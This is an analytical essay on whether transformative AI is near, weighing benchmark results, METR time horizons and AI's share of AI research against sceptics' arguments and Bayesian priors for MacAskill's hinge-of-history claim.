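The best models now get nearly everything right within months on tests designed to challenge AI for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most striking recent case is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that puzzled OpenAI. Each game comes without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

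When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier parts of a long session. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, against 35.2% without it.

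Astra's 99.9% shows what it can do in practice, because customers can use the same memory features, but 62.7% is the better measure of how fast AI is improving. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July just by turning on similar features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such features to keep comparisons fair.

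The nearest precedent is chess. Researchers in the 1950s also chose a hard test in advance, and the machine that eventually passed it could do nothing else. Deep Blue's engineers spent years building knowledge of chess into it. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test in this respect, because nobody could do the same for games they had never seen. Astra also used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. That surprised ARC Prize, which had thought carefully about what AI couldn't do and had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

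But all the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the player can take as long as it likes over each turn. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. When it released the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it does not claim that Astra has it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize credits the model with "effectively reaching human parity", but only "on the benchmark".

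AI systems would be quite likely to beat tests quickly even if transformative AI were far away. People usually write a test to be slightly too hard for the best existing systems, so steady progress is enough to beat it. Companies with enormous budgets can also train their models on similar problems whenever a computer can check the answers. If the chance of seeing tests beaten this quickly is 90% when transformative AI is near and 50% when it isn't, then seeing it multiplies the odds that transformative AI is near by only 1.8. The main objection to even this weak evidence is that, as with chess, success may not carry over to anything else. The evidence would be much stronger if a model that had mastered the tests then did better at unrelated work that nobody had trained it for.

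### The length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It updated its figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. It has each model attempt tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software and AI engineering. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes one that takes a specialist about eight hours, making a Python program run faster on a graphics chip. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

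A time horizon of eight hours means that a model would succeed at about half of the tasks like METR's that take an expert eight hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do any job a person could do in a day.

METR reports how many days the time horizon of the best models has taken to double:

| Period | Older set of tasks | Newer set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
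| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row uses the old estimates for them in both columns. The choice of tasks affects the estimates. Switching to the new set cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes progress look faster although the models had not changed. METR admits it had no strict rule for selecting tasks.

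The exact pace of progress matters little to whether transformative AI will come within twenty years. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring that to about a month of full-time work. This would happen in the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and early in 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. The twenty-year question depends more on whether the trend will continue, and whether a machine that can do a month of programming is close to being transformative.

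Close observers of the trend disagree about whether it will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. But a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative after a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since a trend that will level off can look exponential until it is halfway to its limit.

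METR's measurements also become unreliable for the most capable models, where they would matter most. In May 2026 it said that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model can do nearly all of them, METR has to extrapolate the 50% point beyond its data, and one extra success can move that point by hours. Even for Opus 4.5, the plausible range ran from about three hours to twelve. METR acknowledged the need for longer tasks in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Until it has enough of them, the time horizon can't confirm Amodei's claim that progress has sped up since the summer.

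METR's trend has two good precedents. Moravec also extended a measured trend, in computing power, and it continued roughly as he expected without producing human-level machines. METR's trend is better evidence because it measures what systems accomplish, not hardware power. The ratings of chess programs are a closer match. They rose from the level of a weak amateur in the 1960s to that of the world champion in the 1990s, and anyone who extended the trend would have predicted Deep Blue fairly well. But the ratings measured only chess, so they couldn't be used to predict when machines would be able to do any other kind of work.

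METR's tasks are much more varied than chess, but they mostly have clear instructions and a result that someone can score. Jobs often have neither. The strongest objection is that a model that succeeds on half of such tasks may still be far from able to do the job. If a project needs ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time without noticing its mistakes, it will finish about one project in a thousand. Transformative AI could also arrive through a sudden discovery, with no trend beforehand, so a trend like this one might have an 80% chance of appearing when transformative AI is near and a 40% chance when it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

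### AI that does AI research

I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" would start with AI that does AI research, so the first signs of such AI deserve more attention than another high test score.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

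IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to judge how much that product does, and nobody outside the company has checked the result. The result may still be right, and a rise from 1% to 26% is too large to be a small rating error.

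Even if the 26% figure is exactly right, it measures a share of tasks rather than a gain in research speed. Suppose those tasks took up 26% of the researchers' time and Claude now did them instantly. The remaining work would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 35% faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

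The company's other statements are more modest. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and falls short of the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating research. Some of Anthropic's researchers have said that Claude makes them about four times as productive, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they thought it had made them faster. For this reason, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic for relying on staff surveys. It also warns that AI could speed up research a great deal before it can replace the researchers.

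#### A test on unpublished research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part of research that automatic scoring misses. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One was about controlling language models' personalities, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional computing power and internet access to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would.

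Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but gave up on the best ones after small and badly designed experiments. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults, the agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims. They finished with more than half of their budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

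But the agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Engineering was a large part of the work for human researchers too, so a sceptic who mentions only the rejections leaves out half of the result.

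Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both companies have also released stronger models since. More fundamentally, it is unclear how much progress at AI companies depends on original research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If most of it comes from trying thousands of small improvements and keeping whatever raises a score, agents may already be good at the work that produces most of the progress.

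#### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate when AI's help with research would make progress keep accelerating without any increase in researchers or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links, and the condition is that

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

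The estimate of the first link is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level. Both have grown about threefold a year, so this link is about 1. The estimate of the third link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle link therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, so a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

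Nobody has measured the middle link well. From early 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as some of them say, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they think the effect of each point is growing.

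The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. The paper mentions another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the first link and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which puts the 9% above it. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably exaggerated, and a lower figure would move the result back in the other direction. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the researchers behind the calculation call it "very loose" and say they can't rule out a large acceleration.

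The speed of progress will not quickly show whether the feedback from AI improving AI can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this feedback to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case. AI can improve rapidly for other reasons, such as more spending, while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. The feedback can also become strong enough before anyone notices a change of pace.

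AI now does a large part of the everyday work of the people who build it, which is new. The closest precedent is Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It invented rules of thumb, including rules for inventing better rules, and it helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament two years running. But its improvements did not keep building on each other. People have also used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion.

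Of the four signs, a growing share of research work done by AI seems the least likely to appear if transformative AI is far away. The probability is perhaps 20% if it is far away and 75% if it is near, so the sign is nearly four times as likely if it is near. The strongest objection is that the measured share may grow even if discoveries come no faster. If code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers will ask for much more of it, and AI will do a larger share of the work.

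### The sceptics' case

All four signs measure progress so far without showing how much is still needed. Dreyfus made this complaint in 1965 when he joked about climbing a tree to reach the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called the mistake the first-step fallacy and credited Bar-Hillel with noticing it. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal. If human-level intelligence requires something that today's methods can't provide, a time horizon of a month or even a year may bring it no closer.

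The objection that AI progress is like climbing a tree to reach the moon could be made just as easily the day before success, since small steps sometimes do reach the goal. To show that the comparison fits, a sceptic has to identify the obstacle. Dreyfus did so when he claimed that digital computers could not zero in on what matters, but later programs learned to do something very similar.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of current AI, thinks the obstacle is reliability. He argues that neural networks learn patterns from their training data and fail unpredictably when a case is too different from it. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. His timing looks doubtful, since he wrote in March 2022 that this kind of AI was hitting a wall, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the simple version of his argument,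 because the games were new. But Astra kept track of the games in a compact symbolic shorthand that it made up, and when it had access to a computer, it wrote small programs to solve them. Marcus could fairly say that this is close to the combination he recommended. If so, he was right about the method, but AI has started to develop what he said it lacked.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2018, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence however large they become. Text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so he wants machines that learn to predict the consequences of actions, for example from video. If he is right, all four signs could keep improving without machines reaching human level. Language models could still become transformative if writing software and doing science turned out to need little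 knowledge of the physical world, but nobody has shown that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also worked on the test with unpublished papers, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect change to be slow even if AI keeps improving, because companies have to turn working methods into useful products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they can accept that AI will change the world enormously over many decades. On their view, we should expect excellent test scores and AI-written code long before transformative AI.

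Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, is the most persuasive of the sceptical arguments because it fits what happened with radiologists and driverless cars. It is weakest for AI research itself, because the people who build AI are also its most eager users and don't have to wait for regulators or cautious hospitals. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, the share of the company's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in six months, much faster than electricity spread. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their agents failed at the research, and that inventing better AI still wouldn't make hospitals adopt it any faster.

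### Signs that people chose afterwards

A sign that people pick out only after it appears looks rarer than it is. Suppose twenty feats would impress people, and each has an independent 10% chance of occurring in a boom that isn't leading to transformative AI. The chance that at least one occurs is 88%. If commentators discuss only that feat and correctly say it had a 10% chance, an ordinary boom will look like strong evidence that transformative AI is coming.

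The use of AI in AI research is the sign least open to the charge of being chosen after the fact, because Good said in 1959 that machines designing better machines would be the turning point. But he meant machines that did this better than people, not machines that did a quarter of the tasks under supervision. METR defined the time horizon in 2025, so only the growth since then counts as a prediction that came true. METR observed the earlier growth in retrospect. ARC Prize set its test before any AI system could pass it, but also said in advance that passing would not be decisive. The breadth of language models' abilities surprised nearly everybody, and people decided what it meant afterwards.

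Sceptics also choose which abilities count after seeing what machines can do. They used to cite machines' inability to do the engineering in a research project, and now that machines can do it, they cite a lack of judgement about what is worth publishing. That may be a real obstacle, but the argument would be more convincing if sceptics said now what they would conclude if a machine showed such judgement.

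### Combining the four signs

The rough estimates so far are:

| Sign | Nearest precedent | Chance if transformative AI is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system for many kinds of work | General Problem Solver | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Hard tests falling quickly | Chess | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Growing time horizon | Chess ratings | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| AI doing AI research | Eurisko | 75% | 20% | 3.75 |

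The four ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent in both cases. The product would then be about 30, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 77%. But the signs are plainly not independent, because the same few models produce all of them. METR's tasks even include some from AI research, so a model that improves at those tasks will strengthen two signs at once.

An extreme example shows how large the error could be. Suppose transformative AI is far away, but there is a 25% chance that training large networks works very well on any task with a checkable answer. All four signs appear if it does, and otherwise none do. Each sign then has a false-alarm rate of 25%, and the chance of seeing all four together is also 25%. Someone who multiplied the four rates would get 0.4% and overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 64.

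The combined ratio therefore has to come from asking how likely the whole pattern would be in each case. A person who largely accepts the normal-technology view might put that probability at 40% if transformative AI is more than twenty years away, because good methods usually come decades before their full effects. She might put it at only 60% if transformative AI is near, because transformative AI could also come from a different kind of AI, as LeCun expects. Her ratio would then be 1.5. Someone who was sure that language models are a dead end would put the ratio at 1 or lower.

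A person at the other end might say 75% and 5%, for a ratio of 15. He has to believe that Anthropic's figures measure real research, and that companies with tens of thousands of AI agents working on the remaining problems would very rarely need more than another twenty years to solve them. He also has to see less than a 5% chance that his own methods would make an ordinary boom look like this. These beliefs require a lot of confidence, given how often careful people have been wrong about AI in both directions.

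An estimate based mainly on the historical record falls between these two. No decade from 1956 to 2005 had anything like this pattern, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/7. If the chance of seeing the pattern when transformative AI is near is 70%, the likelihood ratio would be about 5. Ratios of 1.5, 5 and 15 would raise a 10% probability of transformative AI within twenty years to 14%, 36% and 63%, respectively.

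The evidence so far fits the lower half of this range better than the upper half. AI doing AI research is the sign least likely to appear in a false alarm, but the impressive figures for it come from Anthropic's measurements of its own work. In the one careful outside test, AI did well at engineering and poorly at research. If the independent evaluators Anthropic has promised to let in confirm its figures and find that discoveries are also coming faster, a ratio near 15 would become much easier to defend.

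## What the likelihood ratio does to the claim that our time is pivotal

A likelihood ratio of 5, the middle estimate for today's combined evidence, would greatly raise the probability that transformative AI is near. But it would barely change the probability of the hinge-of-history claim, raising MacAskill's prior from 1 in 100 million to only 1 in 20 million.

The required likelihood ratio is the target odds divided by the prior odds. Raising a claim's probability from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) therefore takes a ratio of 99/9, or 11.

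| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Probability after a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 11 million | About 100 million | 1 in 20 million |

A likelihood ratio of 15, the most favourable of the earlier estimates, would raise the probability to at least 10% in the first row but not in the others. Two people could agree about everything AI companies have done this year and still disagree sharply about whether our time is pivotal, if one started at 1% and the other at 1 in 100 million.

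### A prior for the arrival of AI

One way to set a prior for the arrival of AI is to ask how often researchers succeed in building what they set out to build. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she hears how much work and computing power people have put into AI, and that they haven't succeeded yet. Davidson asks what probability she should give to AGI by 2036, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is closer to human-level machine intelligence than to transformative AI, but it's hard to see how the priors for the two could differ by a factor of millions.

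Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year as a trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. But it also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd. He therefore replaces that 50% with a more realistic first-year chance of 1 in X. In the simplest version of his method, if n years have passed without success, the probability of success in the next m years works out as

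m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's preferred value for X is about 300, which gives 16/379, or 4%. X is also roughly the number of years of work that, as seen from 1956, would give an even chance of success.

The 300 comes from several reference classes. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures the list leaves out, he suggests a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an X of 300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a first-year chance below 1 in 130. People have solved about 1 in 170 well-known mathematical conjectures each year, though he doubts this has much to do with AI. He calls all these arguments fairly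 weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, since researchers try much more in a year of enormous spending than they did in a typical year of the 1970s. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts growth in research work instead, and to 15% when he counts growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. He averages over these methods, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

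Decades of failure hardly affect this prior. With an X of 300, seventy years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. The false alarms of the 1960s are a good reason to discount today's excitement, but not to start from a very low prior.

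Davidson's figures date from 2021. Updated to cover the twenty years from 2026, his simple formula gives 5% if X is 300 and 11% if X is 100, so the 10% in earlier examples is near the top of his range for calendar years. The versions based on computing power would give higher estimates, but they already include the investment boom, so treating the boom as a further sign would count it twice.

A likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability that our time is pivotal from 8% to about 30%, so the evidence matters a great deal for this claim.

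### Two priors that conflict

If transformative AI has a 50% chance of making the century in which it arrives pivotal, the probability that our time is pivotal must be at least half the probability that transformative AI is coming now. So if the probability that our time is pivotal is 1 in 100 million, which is MacAskill's prior, the probability that transformative AI is coming now is at most 1 in 50 million. But if the probability that transformative AI is coming now is 8%, the probability that our time is pivotal is at least 4%, or four million times MacAskill's prior.

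No record of past technology supports a figure as low as 1 in 50 million. Davidson's formula gives that figure for 2036 only if X is 800 million, which means that someone in 1956 would have had to expect AI research to need 800 million years for an even chance of success. Davidson thinks 1 in 3,000 is the lowest first-year chance that anyone could easily defend. That gives about 0.5% by 2036, which is 260,000 times as high as 1 in 50 million.

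The assumption of one half is close to what some informed people believe. In Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes that if people develop AI this century that could automate science and technology, there is at least a 50% chance that this will be the most important century ever for humanity, and at least a 25% chance that it will be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He says he doesn't mean these numbers to be precise.

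Part of the conflict arises because Davidson and MacAskill mean different things by "prior". Davidson's prior takes into account that people have been trying to build AI since 1956, while MacAskill's assumes no knowledge of when one lives. In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill says his prior applies before he is "even aware that I'm on Earth". He then observes that he lives very early in a possibly enormous history, when everybody is still on one planet and the economy is growing unusually fast. Growth of 2% a year can't last for many thousands of years, because there are not enough atoms, so most people in a long future would not see anything like it.

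These facts alone raised his probability that this is the most influential time to between 0.1% and 1%, before he considered any specific argument about AI. If he began at 1 in 100 million, they multiplied his odds by between 100,000 and a million. Specific arguments would then only have to multiply the odds by a further 11 to 111 to reach 10%. Under the assumption of one half, a 1% probability for the hinge of history allows a probability of up to 2% for transformative AI now, which is within Davidson's range.

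The factor of 10 million in MacAskill's paper is therefore a misleading standard for evidence about AI, because undisputed facts can supply most of it. He might reply that these facts would fit a pivotal time several centuries from now almost as well. That is a good reason not to let them raise the probability much above 1%, but it doesn't justify going back to 1 in 100 million.

### Ord's and Mogensen's objections

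Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, rejected the uniform prior in his comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. MacAskill says in the interview that Ord thinks of the hinge of history as an event that could happen at any time and has not happened yet. Ord applies a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a success and half a failure to the record instead of one of each. After a thousand centuries without the event, this gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it happens in the present century.

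Counting people instead of centuries gives a much higher figure, because so many of the people who have ever lived are alive now. If 100 billion people lived before this century and 10 billion live during it, Ord's rule gives about 5%, which is the figure MacAskill remembers.

MacAskill objects that the result depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the count begins with the first mammals or the first living cells instead of the first humans, the chance that the present is the hinge becomes much smaller. This objection is serious, and it applies to any count that uses a rule like Laplace's. He also thinks the rule makes it far too likely that the hinge came near the beginning. That matters less to someone deciding when to spend money, who can only choose between now and later.

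Another commenter, the researcher Carl Shulman, gave a better reason to favour early times. Extinction, or a permanent fixing of the world's values, can happen only once. If each century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an event, the chance that the future is still open after 10,000 centuries is about 1 in 22,000. People living after that point could hardly influence anything, so it makes no sense to treat them as being as likely as earlier people to be the most influential.

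MacAskill agrees that we should give some credence to priors like Ord's, and even a little credence greatly reduces the likelihood ratio needed. Someone who gives a 1% chance to Ord's 5% being the right starting point, and a 99% chance to the uniform prior, has an overall prior of about 1 in 2,000. Reaching 10% from there takes a ratio of about 220, compared with 11 million from the uniform prior alone. As with the disaster reports in *Probing the Improbable*, even slight doubt about the method that produced an extremely small probability can make the overall probability much larger.

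Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption but objects to how MacAskill uses it. People who believe in a hinge of history usually think humanity might soon die out, so they can say only that the expected size of the future is vast, not that the future is certain to be vast. The prior must then be the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N. Suppose a raffle has either 2 tickets or 998, with equal probability. The average is 500 tickets, but someone with one ticket has about a 25% chance of winning, rather than 1 in 500, because she might be in the small raffle.

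In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last. If they are, a given person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility alone makes the prior for being that influential at least 1 in 77,000, more than a thousand times MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100 million. Even this higher prior doesn't remove the conflict, because it allows a prior for transformative AI of only about 1 in 38,000.

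The correction has a much larger effect if the claim is about centuries instead of individuals. William Kiely, who also commented on the 2019 post, pointed out that if humanity dies out this century, this is automatically the most influential century of those remaining. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% must therefore give the claim a probability of at least 10%.

MacAskill answers that these futures are not the ones that matter for deciding what to do. He thinks an altruist wants to know how influential people are now if humanity survives and has a vast future, though he admits he isn't "super comfortable" with how his prior deals with extinction. His answer is fair within its limits, but it concerns a different claim from the one that worried Parfit. Mogensen observes that, on MacAskill's definition, knowing that we live at the hinge of history would mean knowing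 that humanity will survive for a very long time. There would then be no urgent need to prevent extinction this century.

### Weakening the link between AI and influence

One could also keep the prior of 1 in 100 million and doubt that transformative AI would make its century pivotal. But to fit this prior with Davidson's 8%, the chance that it would do so has to be about 1 in 8 million, which is much harder to believe than one half. Someone would have to be almost certain either that machines able to do nearly everything people do would not permanently settle anything, or that nobody alive could affect the outcome.

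MacAskill's claim is about individuals, which weakens the link somewhat. Even in a pivotal century, a person picked at random from eight billion has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the million most influential. Multiplying that by Davidson's 8% and a one-half chance that AI makes the century pivotal gives 1 in 200,000, which is still 500 times MacAskill's prior. Most people who ask the question also have more money and know more about AI than a person picked at random.

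Smaller doubts about the link are reasonable. Fast change, for instance, can make influence short-lived. MacAskill gives the example of Betamax and VHS, two rival videotape formats. Getting the world to adopt the better one would have mattered enormously if people had kept using it for a thousand years, but DVDs soon replaced both.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time as people have learned more. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it on causes that made sense then. If this pattern continues, we should leave our money to people who will know better still. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes we are more influential than everyone before us, which is improbable by MacAskill's own method. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million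 most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000.

The strength of the link between transformative AI and a pivotal time also limits how far evidence about AI can support the claim. If transformative AI had only a 5% chance of making our time pivotal, then even certainty that it would arrive next year would make the claim only 5% likely, leaving aside dangers unrelated to AI. Test scores and investment figures can't raise that limit, because they don't show whether people will be able to control what the machines do or whether the results will last.

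### Accepting a tiny prior for AI

The remaining option is to accept that the prior probability of transformative AI arriving now was below 1 in 50 million. MacAskill comes close to this when he argues that people who find the hinge-of-history claim incredible must also reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story. Someone with such a prior would need a likelihood ratio of more than 5 million to give transformative AI even a 10% chance.

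Robert Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill in 2020, thought a prior this low could lead to absurd conclusions. A man in the room where someone is about to press the button for a nuclear war might decide he must be hallucinating, because he was so unlikely to be present at such an important moment. MacAskill replied that really strong evidence can overcome any prior, for instance if you were president of the United States and your staff told you they had built AGI. He added that we don't have evidence like that.

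This reply works for the president but leaves everyone else with no way to predict AI. If faulty reasoning has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the case look convincing, no argument can supply a likelihood ratio above 1,000. People with this prior would have to dismiss every forecast, good or bad, until the machine was running. Greg Lewis, another commenter on the 2019 post, made a similar objection about money. He argued that if sceptical altruists never put the chance that their time is pivotal above 1%, even when the signs are strong, and always wait for something better, they will keep saving through the period they were saving for. MacAskill agreed that people can act on a low probability, but he thought this justified spending only some of the money now.

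The option is also wrong to let a guess about how many people will live in the next billion years overrule the record of how long difficult inventions take, because we know much more about the latter. Karnofsky (2021) also argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than people might think, and Davidson's figures support him.

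### MacAskill's change of view

By 2025, MacAskill was taking the idea of human-level AI within three to five years "really quite seriously". He gave two reasons in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

MacAskill compared two styles of forecasting. People who take what he calls the outside view assume that broad trends will continue and that we are unlikely to live at a special time. People who take the inside view try to understand the mechanisms, and sometimes conclude that a broad trend has to break. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that it would soon change daily life everywhere. MacAskill had been informally checking which style did better since writing his sceptical piece (which he dates to 2017, though the post appeared in 2019). He thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines,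 solar power and progress in AI. Some people who reasoned this way had also invested on their views and earned far higher returns than the market.

He is right to wish he had done the test more formally. He didn't list the inside view's failures, and he may have remembered the successes because they were successes. Even a fair sample of four cases would not prove very much. If good forecasters get such questions right 90% of the time and poor ones 50%, four correct answers in a row favour good forecasting by a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is useful support for trusting these people about AI, but none of the four cases tested whether they could tell which events would shape the very distant future.

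The test also combines two different outside views. The pandemic refuted people who expected ordinary life to continue because it always had. It has little bearing on the self-sampling assumption, which produced the 1 in 100 million figure. MacAskill acknowledges that superforecasters, who mostly rely on the outside view and have excellent records, don't share his current opinions.

His other reason was that the evidence about AI had improved so much that we are in a "radically different position epistemically" from 2017. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, which he considers the crucial ability. Researchers had measured rapid growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. AI was also growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one. That can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress towards AGI in the next five to ten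 years.

This evidence largely answers his 2020 complaint that the case rested on informal arguments. The case can now draw on data and measured trends, and the growth of investment is at least a plausible mechanism. That growth also explains why this decade might be special without relying on a general feeling that one's own time is important. But investment can't keep growing faster than the economy indefinitely. If spending levels off and transformative AI still hasn't arrived, the same argument will imply a lower chance for each year after that.

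His earlier demand about the amount of evidence is much harder to meet. The new evidence clearly doesn't multiply the odds by 10 million, and he doesn't claim that it does. If he starts instead from the 0.1% to 1% that he reached in 2020 from ordinary facts, he needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 11 to 111 to reach a 10% probability. The most favourable estimate of today's evidence, a ratio of 15, would be enough if he started from 1% but not if he started from 0.1%. A ratio of 5 would not be enough from any starting point in that range.

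He seems to have stopped relying on the old prior rather than found enough evidence to overcome it. This is reasonable, since even a small doubt about the uniform prior removes most of its force. But his reasons for changing his mind are nearly all about how soon powerful AI will arrive. His original claim also requires that people alive now can influence the very long run more than later generations can, and neither the four forecasts nor the trends in computing power are evidence for that.
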